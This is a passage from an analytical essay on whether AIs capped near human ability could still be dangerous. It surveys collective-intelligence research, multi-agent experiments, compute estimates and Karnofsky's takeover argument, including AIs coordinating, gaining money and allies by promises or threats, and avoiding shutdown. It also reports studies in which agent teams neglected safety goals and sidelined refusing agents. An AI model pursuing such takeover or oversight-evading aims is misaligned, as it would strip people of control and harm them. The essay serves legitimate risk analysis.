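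A ceiling near human level would directly rule out only the quality form. An AI with the abilities of a skilled professional could still think much faster than one, and a developer could run a great many instances of it. Bostrom's collective form must vastly outperform any existing system across many general fields. Today's companies and scientific communities therefore don't qualify, although they achieve far more than any member could alone.

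### Division of labour

The long version of the Riemann proof would take one person years to read, but a thousand people reading 250 pages each could finish it in a little over eight hours. If every step relied only on results stated earlier, together they could check the whole proof. But none of them would understand the whole argument, so they might not notice what other problems it could solve.

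Dividing the work also lets people specialise. A hundred specialists who have each studied a different field for 20 years have 2,000 years of learning between them, which no individual could match in a lifetime.

The gain from extra workers depends on how much of the work they can do at the same time. Suppose a tenth of a project has to happen in sequence and the rest can be divided perfectly among workers. With n workers, the project takes 0.1 + 0.9/n of the time one worker would need. A hundred workers finish about nine times as fast as one, and even a million can't finish ten times as fast. Thinking faster also shortens the sequential part, so speed and numbers complement each other. Neither helps much if the delay comes from waiting for an experiment.

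### The collective brain

Human groups also keep what their members learn. Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016), in *Innovation in the collective brain*, compare a society to a brain whose neurons are people. They argue that a society's rate of innovation depends heavily on how much people interact, how accurately they pass on what they know, and how much their ideas and practices vary.

Accuracy matters because small losses add up over generations, as they do in model collapse. A society that forgets 1 per cent of its knowledge per generation keeps little more than a third of it after 100 generations, while one that forgets 0.1 per cent keeps 90 per cent. Variety matters because people often make progress by combining existing ideas. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* argues that large leaps usually come from luck and such combinations, and rarely from someone reasoning out how a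 thing works. People can improve a tool that none of them fully understands if they copy the versions that work best.

This theory plausibly explains how people with much the same brains went from stone tools to spacecraft. The contribution of each of the three factors is harder to test, because large, well-connected societies differ from small, isolated ones in many other ways. But the process the theory describes does not require any individual to become more intelligent, so a ceiling on individual minds would not stop it.

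### Pooling judgements

A group can also be right more often than its members. The Marquis de Condorcet proved the classic result in 1785, for a choice between two answers, one of which is correct. If the judges are equally reliable, judge independently and are each more likely than not to be right, the chance that a majority vote is right rises towards 100 per cent as the group grows (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Jury Theorems*, 2021).

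If each judge is right 60 per cent of the time, a majority vote among three judges is right 65 per cent of the time. With 11 judges this rises to about 75 per cent, and with 101 to about 98 per cent, although no individual judge has improved.

Independence is the difficult condition. Judges who never speak to each other may still have seen the same misleading evidence or learned the same wrong theory. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measures the effect with a formula from survey statistics. If there are k judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors, then

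effective number of judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ).

With 101 judges and a correlation of 0.1, the effective number of independent judges is 101/11, or about nine. Nine independent judges who are each right 60 per cent of the time reach a correct majority only 73 per cent of the time. The table gives the results for other correlations.

| Correlation between errors | What 101 judges are worth | What any number of judges is worth, at most |
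|---|---|---|
| 0 | 101 | No limit |
| 0.01 | 50.5 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

A group of judges who always make the same errors is no more accurate than one of them. The formula measures how much averaging reduces random error, so it is only a rough guide to how often a majority will be right.

Some cases also mislead almost everybody. Suppose each judge is right 70 per cent of the time in 80 per cent of cases, but only 20 per cent of the time in the rest, where a convincing witness is lying. On average, a judge is still right 60 per cent of the time. A group of 101 judges will get nearly all of the ordinary cases right and nearly all of the misleading ones wrong, so it will be right 80 per cent of the time, and a group of a million would do no better.

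### Kasparov against the world

In 1999, the chess champion Garry Kasparov played a game over the internet against more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries. His opponents had a day for each move and played whichever move got the most votes. Another champion, Anatoly Karpov, had easily beaten a crowd of internet voters in 1996, so this time the organisers set up a discussion forum and recruited four teenage chess stars to recommend moves.

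On the tenth move, the World Team played a strong move that nobody had played in a recorded game. Irina Krush, a 15-year-old analyst, had discovered it. She then kept a shared record of the team's analysis, adding suggestions and refutations from the forum. This saved people from repeating each other's work and gave voters a detailed argument for each recommendation. Russian grandmasters sent her ideas, and other participants ran chess programs. The team followed her advice on every move from the 10th to the 50th, even on move 18, when the other three analysts all preferred something else.

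Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months. He wrote that he had never put as much effort into any other game.

The crowd played far above the level of nearly all its members. The jury theorem explains little of this, because the votes were not at all independent. The crowd did well because many people searched for ideas and a few organised the results so that the others could recognise the good ones. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What makes us smart*, argue that legal and scientific institutions improve group decisions in a similar way, by shaping how people use and judge information. This was only one game, and Kasparov also had help from two advisers. Still, the game suggests that good organisation can bring a crowd close to the level of the best individual, but not necessarily beyond it.

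### Are some groups smarter than others?

In 2010, the psychologist Anita Woolley and colleagues tried to measure the intelligence of groups the way psychologists measure it in individuals. They gave 192 small groups a variety of tasks, as *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* describes. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and a single statistical factor accounted for about 43 per cent of the differences in performance. This factor also predicted how well the groups later played draughts against a computer (correlation 0.52) and designed a building (0.28). It correlated only weakly (0.15) with the members' average intelligence, and was higher in groups whose members were good at reading emotions and took equal turns speaking.

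Later work has cast doubt on this result. *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) reviewed 14 studies covering 1,359 groups. Woolley and her collaborators had reproduced the factor in every attempt, but every independent attempt had partly or completely failed. Across the studies, the factor correlated at 0.26 with performance on other tasks, but about 80 per cent of the studies were too small to detect such effects reliably. *High-performing teams* cites experiments in which the members' average IQ accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences between groups.

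It is therefore unclear whether a group's success depends more on its members or on how they work together. An AI developer could benefit either way, because it can fill a team with copies of its best model and try thousands of ways of organising the team to find the one that works best. However, these studies compare groups with other groups, so they can't show how far a group can surpass its best member.

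### When teams of AI agents beat one agent

An AI agent is a model that works on a task over many steps, often using software tools. Teams of agents have already produced important research. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) mentions OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which a large number of agents worked together to produce. The equations describe how fluids flow and are the subject of one of the Millennium Prize problems.

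Controlled experiments have had much more mixed results. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team, using nine models and six sets of tasks. Each team had the same total computing budget as the single agent. The table shows how much better or worse the teams scored than one agent.

| Task | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
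|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | +9% | −35% |
| Office work | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line computing | +2% | −19% |
| Software engineering | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in a crafting game | −39% | −70% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can read a company's filings while another follows the news and a third looks at the company's operations, and a coordinator then combines what they found. In the crafting game, each step depends on the one before. A single agent could look up a recipe, place the materials and make the object. The teams wasted effort on jobs such as checking an inventory that every agent could already see.

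By one measure, errors multiplied 17-fold in teams whose agents worked separately with nobody checking their results, but only about fourfold in teams where a coordinator checked them.

Kim and colleagues found that extra agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent could succeed more than about 45 per cent of the time. Teams could remain useful as models improve, because better models let people attempt harder tasks, on which one agent will again fail most of the time. The study also used a fixed budget, and splitting one agent's budget among several tests something different from adding agents that each have their own. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) argues more generally that the outcome of such comparisons depends on what the researchers hold constant.

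Adding agents can also make a team worse. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), teams built from copies of one model typically improved at first as they grew, then declined. The amount of text they had to process rose with the square of the team's size. On logical reasoning tasks, one model's accuracy fell by 27 per cent when the team grew from one agent to eight.

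### Agents that serve different people

Paliskara and colleagues studied agents that each worked for a different person but shared a limited resource. They compared these teams with a single agent, called a coordinator, that served everybody.

In one setting, four to 16 researchers shared an overnight budget for AI use that was too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64 per cent of the best possible value, compared with 30 per cent for teams whose agents could message each other and 7 per cent for teams whose agents couldn't. Among Claude Sonnet 5 agents that could message each other, the share that ever acted fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of 16.

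Teams with messaging also did worse than the coordinator in the other three settings, but some of the problems were easy to fix. In a simulated clinic with a full calendar, agents often gave urgent patients a later date or a place on a waiting list when they should have moved a routine appointment. Three extra instructions raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent. The coordinator had succeeded 84.3 per cent of the time without those instructions.

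A gain that large from a few sentences suggests that many failures came from poor organisation rather than a lasting limit on what AI teams can do. But no single fix worked everywhere. Putting one agent in charge helped with the shared budget, while restricting checkout to one agent made almost no difference when agents placed a group food order or booked a trip. Some of these conflicts also arose because the agents served different people, which would matter less for a team with a single aim.

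### Jobs that nobody owns

A team can also do well at its main goal while neglecting other goals. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave single agents and teams 12 consulting and software tasks that set business goals against ethical ones. On average, teams did better on the business goals but followed their developer's ethical guidelines less closely. If some agents refused to work on a consulting proposal, the others stopped emailing them and finished it without them.

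Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the cause. In one task, agents had to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same model.

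With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. With the less capable Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gap was only about one point. But better models did not always make worse teams. When the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points.

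The main cause in the sepsis task seems to have been diffusion of responsibility, in which people or agents leave a problem to others when they would have acted if alone. Agents in teams mostly kept to their own parts of the program. They were less likely than single agents to test the finished product, notice that it would miss sick patients and try to fix it. These three behaviours accounted for 84 per cent of the gap between single agents and teams. The evidence for this explanation was weaker in the news task.

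Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the researchers told the reviewers to look for safety problems. The most reliable solution was to put one agent in charge of the whole system's safety, with permission to change any part of it, and have the manager write a safety document for everyone. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, but the problem is familiar from human organisations, where splitting a job into parts can leave nobody responsible for the whole.

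### What copies of one model share

Every copy of a model starts with everything the model learned in training, whereas the members of a human team each have to be educated separately. A copy can send its notes to all the others almost immediately, and a developer can duplicate a trained model exactly, without the losses that occur when people teach each other. AI could therefore do much better than people on two of Muthukrishna and Henrich's three factors, interaction and accurate transmission.

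Instances do not automatically share what they learn on the job, though. In the experiments by Srinivasan and colleagues, agents could not see each other's reasoning and had to use messages or shared files. In the simulated clinic, when facts about an urgent patient arrived over several calls, the Sonnet 5 agents sometimes never combined them. Among the patients they failed to book in time, only 47 per cent ever had all their facts known to a single agent.

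Copies are weakest on the third factor, variety. Agents that think alike may all try the same thing when they should do different things. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that could complete up to eight jobs if they spread their requests well. Groups using the model Sol completed 6.0 jobs on average. Giving every agent the same number reduced this to 5.1, but giving each agent a different number raised it to 7.25. Even a simple difference between copies can help them work together better.

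### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

Averaging many answers from the same model can reduce random error, but it doesn't remove the model's own bias. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined rough estimates of unknown quantities. The random differences between one model's answers were almost independent, so they would cancel out in a large enough team. But the model also tended to be wrong in a particular direction on any given question, which averaging more of its answers could not correct.

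Combining different models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Kohli had nine models from seven developers judge how pairs of sentences were related, and used the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The correlation between the models' errors averaged 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to only 2.2 independent judges. Their majority view was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single model. With independent errors, it would have been right about 94 per cent of the time. Human judges make correlated errors too, but Kohli estimates that ten people were equivalent to between four and six independent judges on these tasks.

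Forecasting shows a similar difference. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three leading companies' models on 568 questions, and gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. At a correlation of 0.77, any number of forecasters would be worth at most 1.3 independent ones, compared with five at 0.2. These experiments used older models, but better models may not make more independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

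Shared errors are much less harmful when a checker can pick out the right answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. But at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent, so a perfect checker would let the group reach that score. Mathematicians can use Lean to check formal proofs, but lawyers have no such checker for most questions.

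In Yudkowsky's fizzle scenario, a million copies of von Neumann achieve only a little more than one would. That is a fair description if the copies are identical and vote on a question they all get wrong, but it is much less plausible if they divide up the work, try different approaches and can recognise a solution when one of them finds it.

Copies can also become less alike through experience. One instance might spend months on chip design while another works on drug trials, and each would learn things the other did not. People can share such experience only slowly, by talking and writing. If its customers allowed it, a developer could train the next model on the records of both jobs, and every copy of that model would start with what the two had learned.

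## How AIs no smarter than people could overpower them

Even if no AI ever becomes better than a skilled human professional at any kind of intellectual work, AIs might still overpower people, because their numbers could grow much faster. People have a lot of practice at keeping other clever people in check, but their laws, police forces and armies developed to deal with human opponents, who take about 20 years to grow up and longer to become experts. AIs can double in number as fast as someone can install the computer chips to run them, and nobody has yet had to deal with opponents who multiply that way.

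### Karnofsky's argument

The best-known case for worrying despite a ceiling comes from Holden Karnofsky, who cofounded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), he argues that AIs with roughly human abilities could defeat all of humanity if they tried. By "defeat" he means that they could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. (He now works at Anthropic, and his wife is its president.) The argument goes like this:

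1. A company trains an AI that can do more or less any intellectual work a person could do remotely from a computer, but no better than a skilled person.
2. Training the AI takes vastly more compute than running it, so the company can use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each.
3. The copies do paid work and research. The income buys more hardware and the research gets more copies out of each chip, so there may soon be billions.
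4. The copies share an aim that requires taking power away from people, and they coordinate to achieve it.
5. They obtain enough money, hardware and influence that people can no longer simply switch them off.
6. People then face an opponent with skills like their own and a population that rivals theirs and grows much faster.

Karnofsky compares these AIs to a huge population of highly skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. We would have good reason to worry about them, even if none were cleverer than we are.

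The conclusion needs four premises: there are many AI instances, they share aims opposed to ours, they can coordinate, and they can get money, hardware and influence. All four could hold even if there were a ceiling on each AI's ability. Karnofsky leaves open why AIs would be misaligned, that is, why they would pursue aims or use means that the people responsible for them do not want. He supposes that they are misaligned, "for some weird reason", and asks what would happen next. Someone could therefore accept his argument and still think that AIs are very unlikely to try to overpower people. He thinks people should be nervous about building anything that could defeat them, even before they know why it might want to.

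In the interview *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), Karnofsky says that one can make the entire case for extreme concern while assuming that AI never becomes smarter than a human. He means AIs as capable as the most capable humans, a higher ceiling than the level of a skilled professional. The lower ceiling probably weakens the research in step 3 most, since exceptional people make many of the biggest discoveries. It weakens the rest of the argument less, because good but unexceptional professionals already earn money, write software and run organisations. Karnofsky also doubts that a takeover would necessarily kill everyone. The AIs might give up very little by leaving people to live comfortably on Earth.

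### How many workers one training run could supply

Step 2 rests on a comparison between the cost of training a model and the cost of running it. The adjustable numbers in a language model are its parameters. To produce one token, the model does about two operations for each parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training takes about six operations per parameter for every token in the data, because the training procedure also has to work out how to adjust each parameter. If a model has P parameters and trains on D tokens, the compute that trained it could instead produce

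6PD / 2P = 3D tokens.

The size of the model cancels out. A bigger model costs more to run, but it costs more to train by the same factor.

The compute used to train a model on 30 trillion tokens could produce another 90 trillion. If a human worker produces 10 tokens of speech, writing and thought per second for eight hours a day, that comes to 288,000 tokens a day, or about 26 million in 90 days. The training compute is then enough to run the equivalent of about 3.5 million full-time workers for 90 days, compared with the 2.1 million staff of the world's largest employer. If the training run took 90 days, the same chips could keep all 3.5 million running for as long as the chips lasted.

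All of these assumptions are uncertain. *Counting AGIs*, an essay on LessWrong, lists benchmarks for a person's output from 1.16 tokens a second, the average typing speed, to 13.3. An AI may also need many more tokens than a person to do the same work. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025) reports that GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on software tasks that took people an hour. At that rate, an eight-hour day of work would take 800,000 to 8 million tokens. Chips may also do less useful calculation when they run a model than when they train one. The table shows how much these assumptions affect the result.

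| Change to the assumptions | Full-time workers for 90 days |
|---|---|
| None | 3.5 million |
| A person produces only 1.16 tokens a second | 30 million |
| The AI needs 800,000 tokens for a day's work | 1.25 million |
| The AI needs 8 million tokens for a day's work | 125,000 |
| It needs 8 million, and chips are a quarter as efficient at running models as at training them | 31,000 |
| The model trains on 300 trillion tokens | 35 million |

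The lowest figure is about the size of a large company's workforce, and the highest is about the size of a large country's. Both are far below the world's population.

Karnofsky's figure is far higher. He assumed that training would take 10^30 operations and that running each copy would take 10^14 operations a second. The same number of operations used in training could therefore run copies for a total of 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years of continuous work. That is as much as 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age people would do if they worked for a year without a break, and about 1,100 times as much as in the first row of the table.

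Almost all of the difference comes from the length of training. At 10 tokens a second, Karnofsky's figures correspond to a model with 5 trillion parameters trained on about 33,000 trillion tokens. This is more than 100 times the estimated stock of useful public text, so most of the training would have to rely on something other than existing text, such as reinforcement learning. *Counting AGIs* projects that training runs will not reach 10^30 operations until about 2034. Before then, the compute used for one training run will probably not be enough to run as many AIs as Karnofsky describes.

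### The rest of the world's chips

A company owns more hardware than it uses for a single training run, and the world owns far more than any one company. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had enough hardware for about 7 million "digital workers" on the tasks that AI could then do, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. OpenAI's models were producing roughly 19 trillion tokens a day, compared with 1 trillion in the example above. The estimate depends heavily on the method of counting. Epoch AI notes that dividing OpenAI's compute by an estimate of the human brain's would have given only about 100,000 workers.

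Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, made a similar estimate for the whole world. They used projected shipments of the specialised memory that AI chips need between 2025 and 2027 to work out how many chips it could supply, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip could run. They estimated that 33 to 171 million agents could run at once using today's most capable models. Each could work all 168 hours of the week, so together they could work as many hours as 140 to 700 million people on 40-hour weeks. If the same hardware ran a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the agents could match the hours of about 8 billion full-time workers.

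The hardware that manufacturers expect to ship by the end of 2027 could therefore run the several hundred million AI workers in Karnofsky's scenario. But his scenario differs from the real situation in two major ways. One company owned all of his workers, while these chips will have many owners who also want them for other things. His workers could also do nearly any remote job, and the best models of 2026 still fail to meet an ordinary employer's standard on many tasks.

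Even if AIs stopped becoming more capable, their number could keep growing. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) reports that the capacity to run agents grew much faster than compute, which rose 2.6-fold. The remaining growth, about 1.8-fold, must have come from using compute more efficiently. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* summarises another Epoch study, which found that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If all the leading companies reached the same ceiling, they would have few ways to compete other than on price. If costs fell at that pace for two years, chips that could run 3.5 million AI workers at the start could run nearly 600 million by the end. The pace may well slow, and some of the fall in price may reflect thinner profits, but even a tenth of that growth would add tens of millions of workers.

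*Counting AGIs* calls a period in which AI stays near human level an "AI coldsnap", and argues that its effect on the world would depend largely on how many AIs there were. The cause of the coldsnap would affect that number. If a war had cut off the supply of chips, both the number of AIs and their ability would stay roughly fixed, but if AI had hit a capability ceiling, chip factories would keep running and the number of AIs could keep growing.

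Karnofsky thinks that choosing to run only a few AIs would not remove the danger, because the hardware to run many more would still exist, and anyone who rented enough of it could create them.

### What speed and copying add

A human-level AI could think faster than a human. *Counting AGIs* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said in 2024 that AI could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20 seconds. He put this at 10 to 100 times human speed.

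With a fixed amount of compute, running AI instances faster means running fewer of them. The 3.5 million workers in the example are about 1.2 million instances that never stop, each producing 10 tokens a second. The same compute could run about 120,000 instances at ten times that speed. *Counting AGIs* therefore doesn't treat speed as a separate multiplier, since that would count the same compute twice.

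But a fast worker can do things that ten slow ones can't. An instance that thinks ten times as fast as a person and never rests can get through a year of office work in under nine days, even if every step depends on the one before. Speed would matter especially in a conflict. If a government took a day to agree on a response, such an instance would have the equivalent of 240 hours, or six working weeks, to think about its next move. It would gain much less wherever it had to wait for people, factories or experiments.

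A company may also have enough compute for both speed and numbers. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* (2025) projected that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6 per cent of its compute to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed. A million AIs with only a professional's ability, running at the same speed, would still do as much thinking in an hour as 50 million people.

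Copying removes the need to train each worker separately. If a job takes ten years to learn and an organisation wants 100,000 more people who can do it, training them takes a million person-years. Once one AI instance has learned the job, the organisation needs only the chips to run more copies, and it can switch from a million programmers to a million lawyers within a day. Losses also matter less. An army that loses its experienced officers may take a generation to replace them, but if an AI instance is deleted, the trained model remains and can be run again.

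*How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article from the career advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, describes a hypothetical company that fills each job with copies of the best worker for it, and whose chief executive has time to supervise them all directly. None of them would have to be smarter than a person.

"Human level" in all these cases describes one instance. It limits how hard a problem that instance can solve alone, but not how many problems the fleet can work on, or how quickly. Calling the fleet human-level would be like calling the United States human-level because each of its citizens is. But the fleet still has to organise itself. In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, Phil Trammell argues that millions of virtual researchers may achieve much less than you would expect from their numbers if nobody can divide up their work and combine the results.

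### Would the instances want the same thing?

Karnofsky's argument depends mostly on the AIs sharing aims and coordinating, because people would have little more reason to fear a hundred million AIs that each did the job they were given than to fear human workers.

Unlike human strangers, copies of one model share the dispositions that training gave them. If training left a model with a lasting desire for power, every copy might start out with it. But misalignment can take other forms. An AI that cheats to finish a task is misaligned, but cheating gives it no reason to help another copy cheat at something else. To seize power together, copies would need an aim that extended beyond their current tasks and persisted whatever their different users told them to do.

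In the 2025 80,000 Hours interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky describes a hopeful early stage in which AIs are around human level and somewhat misaligned but don't uniformly seek power. At that stage, people could get useful work out of them with fairly simple precautions.

The danger also depends on whether instances would make the same choice at the same time. Suppose a million instances face a situation in which each has a 1 per cent chance of joining an attempt to take power. If they choose independently, almost certainly about 10,000 will join, and the other 990,000 or so can notice and raise the alarm. If they all respond identically, there is a 99 per cent chance that none join and a 1 per cent chance that all do. The average number of rebels is the same in both cases, but they have any real chance of winning only in the second.

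Copies that think alike also tend to fail alike, which could make them easier to defend against. If one copy can't see the flaw in a plan, perhaps none of them can, and a defence that works against one will probably work against all. Developers can also test copies in thousands of simulated situations before release, which helps if the model behaves in the tests as it would elsewhere. However, if the guards are copies of the same model, they will have the same blind spots as the AIs they are guarding against. Shared flaws are therefore little reassurance until we know which models are the guards and which are the threat.

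Even AI instances with a common aim would have to coordinate. AI teams still do this badly, but better organisation fixed some of their failures in experiments, so the problem may not last. Coordination between AIs from different companies looks harder. Karnofsky said in 2025 that many of the obstacles to a takeover would probably be of this kind, but he also thought people would be in a lot of trouble if almost all AIs were trying to take over, even for different reasons.

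That condition is hard to meet, because AIs with different aims would each have to expect a better deal from the others than from people, and any of them might benefit from warning people about the rest. But revolutionary movements have often brought down a government together before turning on each other. Karnofsky also uses the comparison with revolutions to explain why warning signs might not be enough. There are usually some signs before a revolution, but people can start fighting very quickly once they think they can win.

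### Who controls the physical world

AIs without bodies depend on people for almost everything that keeps them running. People build the power stations, replace the broken chips and guard the data centres, and they can turn the machines off.

A ceiling near human level would make this dependence harder to escape. A superintelligence might invent some way to do without existing industry, but AIs with the abilities of good engineers would have to build factories and robots at roughly the usual pace. If they got rid of people before then, their hardware would soon start to fail.

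The same 80,000 Hours article on feedback loops argues that without robots, extra intelligence eventually stops being useful, for example once everyone has 100 experts checking every tiny decision. But it estimates that the world's car factories, which make about 90 million cars a year, could produce between 100 million and 1 billion human-sized robots a year if their owners converted them. Robots that can do most of people's physical work don't yet exist. If they did, companies would have strong commercial reasons to build them in large numbers and let AI control them, so AI might depend on people for physical work for years, but perhaps not for many decades.

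Karnofsky thinks AIs could overpower people without waiting for robots. Heads of government control armies and power stations without touching either, because other people do what they ask. AIs could earn and spend money, and win human allies with promises or threats. People might also put them in charge of vehicles or weapons in the ordinary course of business. He accepts that the possibility of a shutdown would make it harder for AIs to take power, but he expects that a large enough population of AIs would find some way to protect itself.

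This is the most speculative part of his argument. He gives examples but doesn't estimate how likely any of them is to work, and human institutions would be trying to prevent them. People's growing reliance on AIs is a more ordinary process, and may be a better reason to doubt that people will keep control. The more people rely on AIs, the more disruptive it becomes to switch them off, just as a city can do without a new tram line but not without electricity.

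People can also keep the authority to make decisions while understanding less of what they are deciding about. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicts that within a year or two, each leading AI company's workforce will grow from thousands of people to hundreds of thousands of workers, nearly all of them AIs. It suggests that people will still argue over which research should get the compute, because such decisions are harder to automate than programming. But those people will increasingly depend on AIs to tell them what the research found.

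According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), by June 2026 the heaviest 1 per cent of daily users at OpenAI regularly had its programming agent, Codex, do more than 60 hours of work a day by running several agents at once. Nobody can properly check 60 hours of work in an eight-hour day. So although people start with a very large advantage because they control the physical world, they may gradually give it up for convenience.

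### AIs on people's side

If many companies and governments have AI, they might be able to use it to stop anyone else's AI from taking over. Karnofsky replied to this objection in 2022 that spreading AIs among many owners doesn't help if the AIs collectively have different goals from people and are willing to work together, because "what matters is the total number and resources of AIs vs. humans". His reply assumes that nearly all the AIs would side against people, which is the point in dispute.

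He has since given the idea much more weight. In his 2023 interview with Wiblin and Harris, he described a world in which safe AIs outnumber dangerous ones and keep them in check, as law-abiding people generally do with criminals. In 2025, he said a side with 90 per cent of the resources has usually won.

This objection is much stronger if there is a ceiling. A superintelligence running on a tenth of the world's compute might outwit everyone controlling the rest. But if no AI can exceed a skilled professional, a fleet with a tenth of the compute can do only about a tenth of the thinking. It would face nine times as many AI workers of equal ability, plus 8 billion people and nearly all the world's factories and weapons.

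The hardware is also still fairly spread out. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI compute in 2025, but its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* (2026) adds that the leading companies may capture a much larger share within a few years. Chip owners also don't necessarily control the AI that runs on their chips. Many may choose to run the same few models, so a fault in one model would appear in data centres all over the world.

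The objection's weakest point is that it requires the AIs on people's side to be trustworthy. Companies train their models on much of the same text using similar methods, so their models may have similar faults. Nine tenths of the world's AIs would be poor protection against the others if they shared the others' unwanted aim or did nothing to stop them.

Even so, the most serious objections to Karnofsky's argument are that the instances may not share an aim and that people would have AIs of their own. Both objections are weaker the more widely AIs share the same faults. AIs limited to human level would find it very hard to overpower people if few of them are misaligned, or if each model is misaligned in its own way. But if one way of training gives most of them the same hostile aim, their numbers and speed could be enough, and the ceiling would offer much less protection than it seems to.

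A lasting ceiling would also give people more time to find out which of these is true and act on it. Karnofsky hopes that AIs near human level could do an enormous amount of AI safety research before anything more capable arrives, and 80,000 Hours describes the possible amount as "millions of person-years" within a few months. The earlier example gives a similar figure, since 3.5 million workers would do about 1.4 million person-years of work in 90 days, at 230 working days a year.

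If AI hit a ceiling, people could take decades over that research instead of having to finish it before superintelligence arrived. They would still have to judge whether the research was any good, and AI models are not yet reliable at choosing between safety proposals. Wiblin made a similar point in the 2023 interview, joking that the plan was to ask agents we don't trust "to make themselves trustworthy". Karnofsky agreed that there was a lot to hate about the idea, but thought it could work.

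## Other dangers below a ceiling, and what a ceiling would make easier

AI limited to human level could do great harm without trying to take over. It might do exactly what criminals or would-be dictators ask. People might also hand over so much work to AI, each for sensible reasons, that they end up with little say in how the world runs. Neither danger requires AIs to share an aim or work together, so the best objections to Karnofsky's takeover argument don't apply.

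### Expert help for attackers

Few people want to kill large numbers of strangers, and few know how, so people with both the wish and the skill are extremely rare. Suppose one adult in a million would carry out such an attack if they could, and 100,000 people have the necessary training. If the wish and the training are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is 0.1. An AI that gave the same skill to 100 million people would raise the expected number to 100, even if it had no knowledge that the trained people lacked.

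The numbers are invented, and besides skill an attacker needs materials, equipment and the ability to carry out difficult procedures. The main dispute about biological weapons is over how much these other obstacles matter. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which governments commissioned, reviews the evidence up to December 2025. One OpenAI model outperformed 94 per cent of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. In one experiment, people using AI without safeguards did substantially better at harmless tasks that stand in for weapons work than people with only the internet. Earlier experiments had found little or no benefit, though they were small and used weaker models. Laws and treaties prevent researchers from testing real weapons work, so nobody knows how far success at the harmless tasks would carry over to it.

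AI companies' own thresholds for this kind of danger don't require superintelligence. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI rates a model's capability as "High" if the model could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and it may not release such a model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. At the next level, "Critical", it must have safeguards in place even during development. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each added safeguards to new models because of possible biological or chemical misuse. OpenAI and Anthropic had no proof that their models had crossed the relevant thresholds, but could not rule it out.

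The evidence of real misuse is much stronger for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* distinguishes between letting less skilled people carry out attacks and making attacks do more damage. Bengio and colleagues describe signs of both. Criminals sell ready-made AI tools to people who could not write their own, and in November 2025 a developer reported that attackers had used its models to automate 80 to 90 per cent of the work in a break-in. It is still unclear how much AI has increased the number or severity of attacks overall, partly because better detection also makes attacks look more common. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that from December 2025 to August 2026 the company disrupted attempts to use Claude for purposes including cyber operations, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse.

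AI's cyber capabilities have since grown. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, then an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

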